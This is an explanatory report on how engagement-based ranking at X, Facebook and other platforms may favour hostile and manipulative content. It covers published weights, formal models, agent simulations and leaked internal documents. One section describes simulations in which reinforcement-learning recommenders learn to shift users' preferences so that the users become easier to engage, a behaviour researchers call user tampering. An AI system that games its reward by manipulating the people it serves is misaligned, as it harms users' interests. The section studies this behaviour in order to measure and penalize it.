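# How engagement incentives and ranking algorithms drive online platforms toward toxicity and manipulation

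## How engagement ranking works and what it is accused of

Most large social media platforms use engagement-based ranking to order the posts in a user's feed. Software predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching each post, combines those predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Critics say this favours hostile and manipulative posts, rewards people for writing more of them and so worsens a platform's culture over time. Researchers usually compare it with the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

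Engagement here means recorded user actions, and platforms differ in which actions they count. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), which describes data that Twitter released for a research competition, counts likes, replies, retweets (passing a post on to one's own followers) and quotes (passing it on with a comment). Other platforms also count passive behaviour. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

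### Why platforms want activity

A platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer. Messing (2023) explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that showing people engaging posts when they log in keeps them on the site, where they see advertisements and generate data that helps target later ones.

Twitter's engineers described the same goal in friendlier terms on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software project (2019). They reported that users were more satisfied with a ranked timeline, had more conversations and were more likely to come back. The two accounts are compatible, since a person who returns because the site is useful also sees more advertisements. But a visit brings in revenue whatever the reason for it, even if the user spends it arguing with strangers.

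### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, offers the best view of the machinery because it published part of its code in March of that year. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the steps. For each request the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. A simple statistical model cut the pool down. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and produced a set of probabilities for each remaining post: the chance that this user would like it, reply to it, retweet it and so on. Finally the system multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and sorted the posts by the total:

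S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight of that action. Engineers can check the probabilities against what users go on to do. The company chooses the weights according to how much it wants each kind of action, and data cannot show that a weight is correct.

The 2023 weights included 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. In an example that counts only likes and replies, post A has a 10% chance of a like from a given user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 3% chance of a like from the same user and a 5% chance of a reply.

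- Post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.69

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The formula does not include the content of a reply, so a predicted thank-you counts as much as a predicted insult.

Some actions count against a post. *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide from the marketing-software vendor Tweet Hunter, gives the 2023 weights as −74 for a negative reaction (blocking or muting the author, or asking to see less) and −369 for a report. If the model also predicts a 0.7% chance that the user will react negatively to post B, B's score falls by 0.518 to 0.172, and A ranks first instead. The formula therefore raises a provocative post's score when people are likely to reply but lowers it when they are likely to mute the author. We can't tell from the weights alone which happens more often.

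These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions, though readers of the code have often misread them to mean that one reply "is worth" 27 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces X's more recent code, adds that the weights partly correct for how common an action is, because reports are so rare that only a very large weight lets a predicted report affect the score at all. The reply weight also caused confusion in 2023. Messing put a reply at 27 retweets, twice the figure that Li and Gao use. Twitter edited the file of weights soon after the release, which may explain the gap, or someone may have mixed up retweets with likes, since the reply weight of 13.5 is 27 times the like weight of 0.5.

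The order also depends on more than the sum. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) notes that rules of thumb and other models adjusted the ranking, and the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four.

### What X has published since

X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 to keep the public code up to date. According to Social Media Today, the company did not do so, and the 2023 release had already left out some elements. X released code again in January 2026, and Musk promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new code replaced the prediction model with one based on the design of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, but kept the weighted sum. In August 2026 X published much more, including the current weights. The table compares them with the 2023 weights. The August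 figures come from Li and Gao and from Social Media Today, which cites Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the code.

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now "repost") | 1.0 | about 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | none | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none | about 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, grouped with block and mute | −43 |
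| Block | −74, as above | −31 |
| Mute | −74, as above | −59 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights, post A from the example scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.265, so B still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. JOPR found other adjustments to the scoring that can reverse this order. If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score. If A comes from a mutual contact and B from a stranger, A therefore ranks higher, with a score of 0.25 against about 0.20 for B.

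X made that change to reduce hostility. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry, because angry replies caused people to see more of the same. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes the post, along with Bier's claim that boosting replies to friends had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gives no data for that figure. Bier also called the change a 15-fold boost, but by JOPR's reading of the code, X added 15 to a base of 5, which is a fourfold boost.

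Bier's account is hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's diagnosis. They class replies as thoughtful, because they take reading and writing, and likes and retweets as impulsive. They fault weighted sums because high predicted impulsive engagement can make up for low predicted thoughtful engagement. They have some evidence for the division: among election-related tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, and 46.4% on tweets linking to mainstream news. But that evidence concerns unreliable sources, and a furious reply also takes reading and writing. Giving replies a weight that helps against misinformation could well make hostility worse.

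X has continued to change its ranking weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the latest code and reports that by December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's notes, these posts get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

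Published code can reveal only part of how a ranking system behaves. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders can now run parts of the ranking system themselves. Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can verify that the public code is the code in use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a deeper problem with the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. He argued that a ranking system's effects depend on the trained models, the data and the feedback loop between users and the algorithm, none of which are in the code. Published weights show what a company told the system to prioritize, but finding out what users saw requires looking at real feeds.

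### What the words mean

Toxicity, in most of this research, means rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers usually measure it with Perspective, a Google classifier that scores a comment from 0 to 1, roughly the chance that a reader would find it toxic. The tool made it possible to score millions of comments, but its weaknesses affect much of the evidence. It responds mainly to wording, so a calm sentence that denies a group's humanity can score lower than friendly swearing. It also scores text without accounting for the picture, the thread or the relationship between the speakers. Dialect can affect results too. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that tweets by African Americans were up to twice as likely as others to be flagged as offensive by classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets. Studies that count "toxic comments" must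 also choose a cut-off score, and the count depends on that choice.

These errors matter less when a study compares two feeds scored by the same tool than when it reports a platform's absolute level of toxicity. They can still bias a comparison if the two sets of posts differ in dialect, topic or slang, as comments written decades apart certainly do. Milli and colleagues asked readers to label the tweets in their own feeds, then put the same questions to the language model GPT-4. Readers may misjudge an author's emotions because of their own politics, and the model could not see images or linked pages. Both sets of labels gave broadly the same results, which makes those results more credible than either set would alone.

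Out-group animosity is hostility toward a political or social group that the speaker does not belong to. It only partly overlaps with toxicity. For example, "People who vote for them want children to suffer" is hostile to an out-group but contains no rude word, while an insult between two football fans is toxic but has no political target. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. It is a property of people, whereas toxicity and out-group animosity are properties of posts. Surveys often measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate their warmth toward a group.

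Manipulation is harder to define. Here it means influence that serves the influencer's goal by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, whether or not anyone intended it. Intent is left out because a ranking algorithm can promote anger without any engineer wanting it to, if anger predicts replies and the algorithm gives weight to replies.

Whether a feed exploits its users or serves them depends on what one accepts as evidence of what they want. Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, so a person who stops at a post or replies to it gets more like it. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, objects that people engage sometimes out of agreement and sometimes out of anger,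 and that platforms treat both as signs of what people want. Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may tell a survey what they think they ought to want. A gap between the two may therefore indicate manipulation but does not prove it.

### Four claims inside one charge

Amnesty International (2025) has made one of the most serious accusations of this kind. After an attack in the UK in 2024, false claims that the perpetrator was a Muslim immigrant or asylum-seeker spread online, and as hateful posts circulated on X, mobs targeted mosques and refugee shelters. Amnesty examined X's published ranking code and argues that companies have a duty to avoid contributing to such harm through the design of their platforms. The undisputed order of events doesn't show how much of the spread came from the ranking and how much from people's own following and sharing. An accusation like this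 one also combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

The narrowest claim is that, given the same pool of posts, a ranking algorithm shows users more hostility than a neutral order would. This is hard to test. Hostile posts may be popular because people chose to follow hostile accounts, and Milli and colleagues point out that many earlier studies did not control for this. They cite the theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Later work found that viewers often reached those videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Comparing a ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one from the same accounts removes most of this problem. A sceptic can still answer that people like the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, so it helps to ask users whether they do.

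The commercial claim is that hostile content raises engagement. If this is true, a platform that removes hostility loses activity and revenue, and its good intentions will not last long. Companies could profit from making their feeds less hostile if the claim is false. Removing hostile posts from some users' feeds and measuring how much time they then spend on the platform is a better test than counting replies to angry posts, because a person who replies furiously today may quit the app next month.

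Critics also claim that exposure changes readers, making them angrier, more hostile to the other side or more mistaken about what it believes. The contents of a feed are not enough to show this, because people may scroll past abuse unmoved or arrive with their opinions already fixed. Studies that measure how people feel about their opponents just after reading a tweet also cannot show whether they dislike those opponents more after a year, which would be a much larger effect.

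The broadest claim is that engagement ranking changes a platform's culture. According to this argument, posters see what gets attention and produce more of it, while those who dislike the result fall silent or leave. These system-wide effects appear only when a ranking rule applies to everyone. An experiment that gives a few thousand volunteers a gentler feed cannot detect them, because the people whose posts appear in that feed still write for an audience under the old rule. This claim has the largest consequences and is the hardest to test, since researchers cannot run a second copy of the platform under a different rule for ten years.

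## What formal models and simulations predict

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this about British monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the familiar wording. In a feed, time spent starts out as a fair sign of value, because people probably spend more time on posts they value. Once a platform selects posts for the time they attract, it also selects anything else that holds attention, such as quarrels and misleading headlines. Time spent then keeps rising but becomes a poorer guide to what people value.

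Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb and cannot be used to predict whether or how far a measure will drift from what it is meant to track. Researchers can use formal models with stated assumptions to derive the conditions under which more engagement leaves people worse off, but these models cannot show that a real platform meets those conditions.

### When longer sessions serve users worse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that a platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

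Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and its wishes count as the person's real interests. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The user views items one after another. Each item that system 2 still wants has an average value of v, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Two probabilities determine how long a session lasts:

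- The span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item triggers system 1, which then goes on to the next item whatever system 2 wants.

A session therefore has two phases. At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives the expected session length T and the expected net benefit S:

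T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if S would be negative. The table applies the formulas to four invented catalogues, all with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Catalogue | Span q | Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
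| More substantial | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the original catalogue with the more moreish one lengthens sessions by half but reduces the user's benefit by a third. The more substantial catalogue lengthens sessions by the same amount but raises the benefit by two thirds, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made.

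In the last row, a session would have a net benefit of −1.5, so the user never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". If the platform gradually raises moreishness, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. With these numbers, sessions are longest, at 15 items, when the user's benefit has fallen to zero.

Engagement and user benefit do not always diverge like this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A series of videos that drags out an explanation is an example of the second case, and it can waste the time of even a user with perfect self-control. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available. They also suggest that platforms assess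 their content by surveying users after sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness.

The model applies to hostile posts only if those posts keep people on the platform who would rather leave. It has no variable for hostility, and it counts a furious argument as a benefit if the user is glad to have read it. The result also depends on treating system 2's preferences as the user's true preferences. The loss is smaller if impulsive pleasures also count toward the user's welfare. Still, the conflict the model describes seems to be common. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, put the share of social media users with self-control problems at up to 60%, and later audits have measured gaps between revealed and stated preferences.

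### How creators and companies respond

Posts do not come from a fixed stock, because their creators can adapt to the ranking. In the model of Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks" such as clickbait or offensive language. Both raise engagement. Tricks are the cheaper way to do it, and users dislike them. One version of the model, with Twitter in mind, uses these formulas:

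engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of a post that took no effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those with a benefit of at least zero, and creators know this when they decide what to make.

Suppose t and α both equal 1. A creator who adds no quality can use one unit of tricks before users turn away, for an engagement score of 1. A creator who adds two units of quality can use three units of tricks, for a score of 5. The user's benefit is zero in both cases, because the second creator's extra tricks cancel out the extra quality. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and the model predicts clickbait headlines on good work as well as bad.

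If all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement-based ranking leaves them worse off than choosing posts at random. In the simplest case, tricks take no effort, and creators competing for engagement add them until the user's benefit reaches zero. When the platform chooses at random, creators gain nothing from adding quality or tricks, so posts contain neither and users receive α. If α is zero or negative, both methods give users zero benefit. If users differ in tolerance, engagement-based ranking can do better than random selection, and Immorlica and colleagues construct such cases with two types of user.

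Ranking by engagement can also hurt the platform, by producing less total engagement than ranking by quality would. This can happen when the audience contains many groups with widely separated tolerances, because each creator then aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. It does not happen when all users are alike. To rank by quality in practice, a platform would first need some way to measure it.

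Immorlica and colleagues also find that, with identical users, the average quality of what people consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators must put into tricks some of the effort they could have put into quality. Publishing the ranking code makes tricks easier, so they suggest that releases like Twitter's may improve quality. But higher quality does not necessarily make users in this model happier. When tricks take no effort, quality is at its highest, but the tricks cancel out all of the benefit.

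To check the link between quality and tricks, they used tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 people. They treated the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the reverse-chronological one. This fits the model but is only a weak test of it, because likes are themselves a form of engagement and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

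In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if it makes them spend more time on the platform. A platform funded by subscriptions has no such incentive in their basic model, because people will pay less for a service that harms them.

That difference weakens if users care how active other people are. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add this assumption and find that harmful content can make a subscription more attractive by keeping other users active. A subscription platform may choose to show such content if many of its users are not very sensitive to price. They also find that an advertising platform can profit from showing harmful posts while removing some of them, since users may enjoy seeing rules enforced.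 Visible moderation is therefore weak evidence that a company has stopped profiting from harmful content.

Competition might limit the damage, since users can leave for a less harmful service. Banchio and colleagues model two platforms that each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. They find that campaigns to raise awareness of such content can benefit all users but may also increase the dominant platform's market share.

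### Recommenders that gain by changing the user

All of these models hold people's tastes fixed, but a recommender might also raise engagement by changing them, since a click counts the same whether the taste behind it is old or new. The concern applies mainly to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The weighted sum that X uses scores a post by what the user is likely to do with it now. Training a recommender on engagement over many weeks can also reward showing a post that gets little response today but makes the user easier to please later, perhaps by giving them a strong taste for a subject with plenty of posts.

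*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees. Users in two other regions of the circle made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The simulated users also drifted toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

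The reinforcement-learning recommender drove users into one region and earned an average total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the immediate response. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes. Reinforcement learning scored −0.08 and the immediate-response recommender 1.99. They also trained a version with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

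In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) use causal diagrams to trace how a recommender can learn to shift its users' preferences, a strategy they call user tampering. In their simulation of a simple media recommender, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do this to the simulated users through its recommendations.

These simulations show that the incentive exists and that an algorithm can find it, but not that any deployed recommender acts on it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The harm is also hard to define, because people acquire new tastes all the time and many are glad of it. Random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without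 a recommender.

It is also unclear how many platforms use reinforcement learning. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe recommenders of this kind as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Four years earlier, Carroll and colleagues cited work by YouTube, Meta and others in which the method had significantly improved real-world performance, so some companies have at least tried it. Ordinary ranking has some of the same problem. In the circle simulation, the short-sighted recommender pulled users toward the same region, but less strongly. A company can also optimize for the long run without reinforcement learning if its staff test many sets of ranking weights and keep the one that brings people back most often.

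### Simulated platforms without engagement ranking

Changing the ranking may not repair a platform that becomes divided even without engagement-based ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small platform with 500 users, all run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona from a US election survey, including party, age, religion and interests. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted other posts and chose whom to follow.

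The network split along party lines, with about 92% of follows staying within a party. This is an average score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that agents follow only their own side and 0 means an even mix. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents tended to attract more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg's main simulation cannot support their conclusion that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization, because it used a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the agent did not follow, and the software favoured heavily reposted content when it chose those posts.

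A variant of the simulation that showed strangers' posts newest first gives better evidence. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular agent had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the party split remained, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a neutral feed, though they did not test this. They attribute the lasting split to reposting. Agents discover new accounts through reposts, so partisan choices about what to repost also shape who gains followers.

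A different ranking rule still reduced division slightly in the simulation. When the software favoured posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning, the share of follows within a party fell to about 87%, and the link between partisanship and influence weakened. This also made attention slightly more concentrated. Removing engagement-based ranking did not reduce division at all.

The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom but did not measure rudeness, so its results are more relevant to division than to toxicity. A language model prompted to simulate a Republican or a Democrat may also produce a caricature. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns, but their output could reflect the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further research.

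Researchers have begun to compare such agents with people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 agents reacted to real posts from X over 20 steps. The researchers tried three ways of getting agents to engage with verified news, and moving news higher in the feed worked best. They checked one of the three, adding more news, against a study of human users and found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is some reason to trust agents to predict how people first react to a changed feed, but it is much weaker support for a simulation in which small errors in thousands of decisions can add up to a different network.

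### A popularity ranking with real participants

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) combines a model with experiments on people. The model ranks ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. An article gains one point of popularity when someone clicks on it and a bonus if that person also likes or shares it. Popular articles move up the list. In the personalized version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users have separate lists, each ranked only by that group's activity.

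In a first experiment, 432 Americans saw the articles in random order so that the researchers could measure three habits. People were about 9% more likely to click on an article for each place higher it appeared in the list. They preferred articles that matched their own politics. People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

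The third habit gives extreme users extra influence when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 100 points, a click adds an average of 51 points if it comes from someone who likes or shares half the time, compared with 36 from someone who does so 35% of the time. Articles that extreme users prefer therefore rise in the ranking, and other people on the same side click on them more because they are near the top.

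The second experiment tested this loop with 1,534 people and lists that changed as they clicked. Some saw a shared list ranked only by clicks, and others saw personalized lists with the bonus of 100. With personalized lists, clicks on extreme articles from the user's own side rose by about 20% among both left-wing and right-wing participants, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. The average extremity of clicked articles rose for all four topics, though the increase for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between what the left and the right clicked on widened for every topic except gender policies.

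Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the ranking had no time to change anyone's mind. The list changed because earlier participants' clicks had moved different articles to the top. What people clicked on therefore depended on how the ranking had treated other people's clicks, which is a small example of a system-wide effect.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of personalization, because participants got both or neither. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations, where each made matters worse and personalization had the stronger effect on the gap between left and right. The bonus was also much larger than the one in Twitter's 2023 weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. "Extreme" refers to the political position of the news outlet, so an extreme article could be polite. The experiment supports the claim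 that engagement ranking can favour political extremes, but does not show whether it favours abuse.

### Results that depend on the assumptions

Other reasonable assumptions can produce the opposite result. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates an endless feed like TikTok's, in which users' opinions shift as they watch. The recommender learned from each user's likes and viewing time. Polarization went down when it also favoured content that was popular with other users. The simulated population was prone to polarize if it began with neutral opinions, but did not become more polarized if it was already polarized at the start.

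The finding on popularity seems to contradict D'Ignazi and colleagues, but the two models count popularity differently. Davidson and Ye count it across the whole population, which puts some of the same content in front of both sides, while the personalized lists in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations count it within each political camp. In those simulations, too, the left and right were closest together when everyone shared one list. So the effect of rewarding popular content may depend on whether popularity is counted across everyone or within each camp.

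The range of content a recommender can choose from can also affect the outcome. A 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues had one user and two possible articles, one at each extreme of a topic. The user's opinion became more extreme, probably because the model included no moderate articles. Davidson and Ye built on this model and gave their recommender a small range of content that included neutral items, which reduced polarization and radicalization.

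Most of these models also treat users as passive, though many people know that their clicks train the system. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. In the paper's model, an organized group can improve the recommendations of a minority with unusual tastes by engaging with content that the system would otherwise neglect. A platform that maximizes engagement also gains, because the campaign adds activity, and it would gain in the same way from an organized group that set out to spread abuse.

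## What companies' own records and experiments show

Real data is needed to establish whether a platform profits from content its users dislike, because formal models can show only that it might. Companies know what they design their ranking systems to maximize, and they can test a change on millions of people at once, but they rarely publish the results. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and disclosed in 2021. Twitter published some of its own studies, and lawsuits have since revealed more records from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

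The leaked documents are an uneven sample, because Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. Gizmodo, which released some of the papers on ranking, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many of the staff quoted in the documents worked on the company's integrity team, whose job was to find problems. Press accounts of their tests also often leave out the size of the effect. Still, the staff were writing for colleagues who could check the same data, and they had little reason to make their employer look worse than it was.

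### The 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led to what the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually abandon the site.

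Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those adjustments, a significant comment was worth 30 likes, so a post with 200 likes earned 200 points, while a post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments earned 620. The published description doesn't distinguish friendly comments from furious ones. Twitter's 2023 weights had a similar ratio of 27 to 1 between replies and likes, although Facebook's points scored interactions and Twitter's weights multiply predictions.

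Facebook built MSI quickly. CNN quotes an internal note from December 2017 in which staff asked how to use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in little more than a month. A spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on significant research and Facebook had tested several versions before launch. She also denied that it was a "sea change", saying the earlier ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

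The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. These results complicate the claim that platforms simply maximize viewing time, because Facebook accepted less of it to slow the decline in comments and increase daily visits.

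### Complaints from publishers and political parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles on self-care and animals struggled to attract readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a general loss of traffic does not explain why the divisive posts did so well.

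Two Facebook researchers described similar complaints from political parties in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

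These accounts address the broadest claim against engagement ranking, that it changes what people post, but they come from people with something to gain. A party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame Facebook for it. The Polish figure is also one team's estimate, not a count of posts.

Data from outside the company are suggestive at best. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public Facebook pages about politics and society rose 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking rule. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

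Facebook's own data scientists blamed the heavy weight that its ranking gave to reshares, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". When Hagey and Horwitz asked the company about the documents, spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but the staff had made a narrower claim about how the ranking affected posts on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that the integrity team existed to find and limit the damage.

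### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook's integrity team proposed several remedies for the problems caused by reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the algorithm that ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

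Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to her memo, he was willing to test it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is the clearest case in the leaked papers of a company leader making a safety measure depend on engagement.

Facebook went further in August 2021, when it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. The company's move away from political content also affected journalism. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied more than 5 million posts from 40 news organizations in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. Demoting a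 whole subject reduces the reach of careful reporting as well as abuse.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017, before MSI, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five times as valuable as a like. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's early warning that feeds could end up with more "controversial than agreeable content" and that the change might let in spam, abuse and clickbait.

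Internal research in 2018 supported the warning. Posts that drew many angry reactions were more likely to contain toxic or low-quality civic content and misinformation about politics or health, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Giving angry reactions less weight limited the spread of such posts. Users also said in surveys that they disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts.

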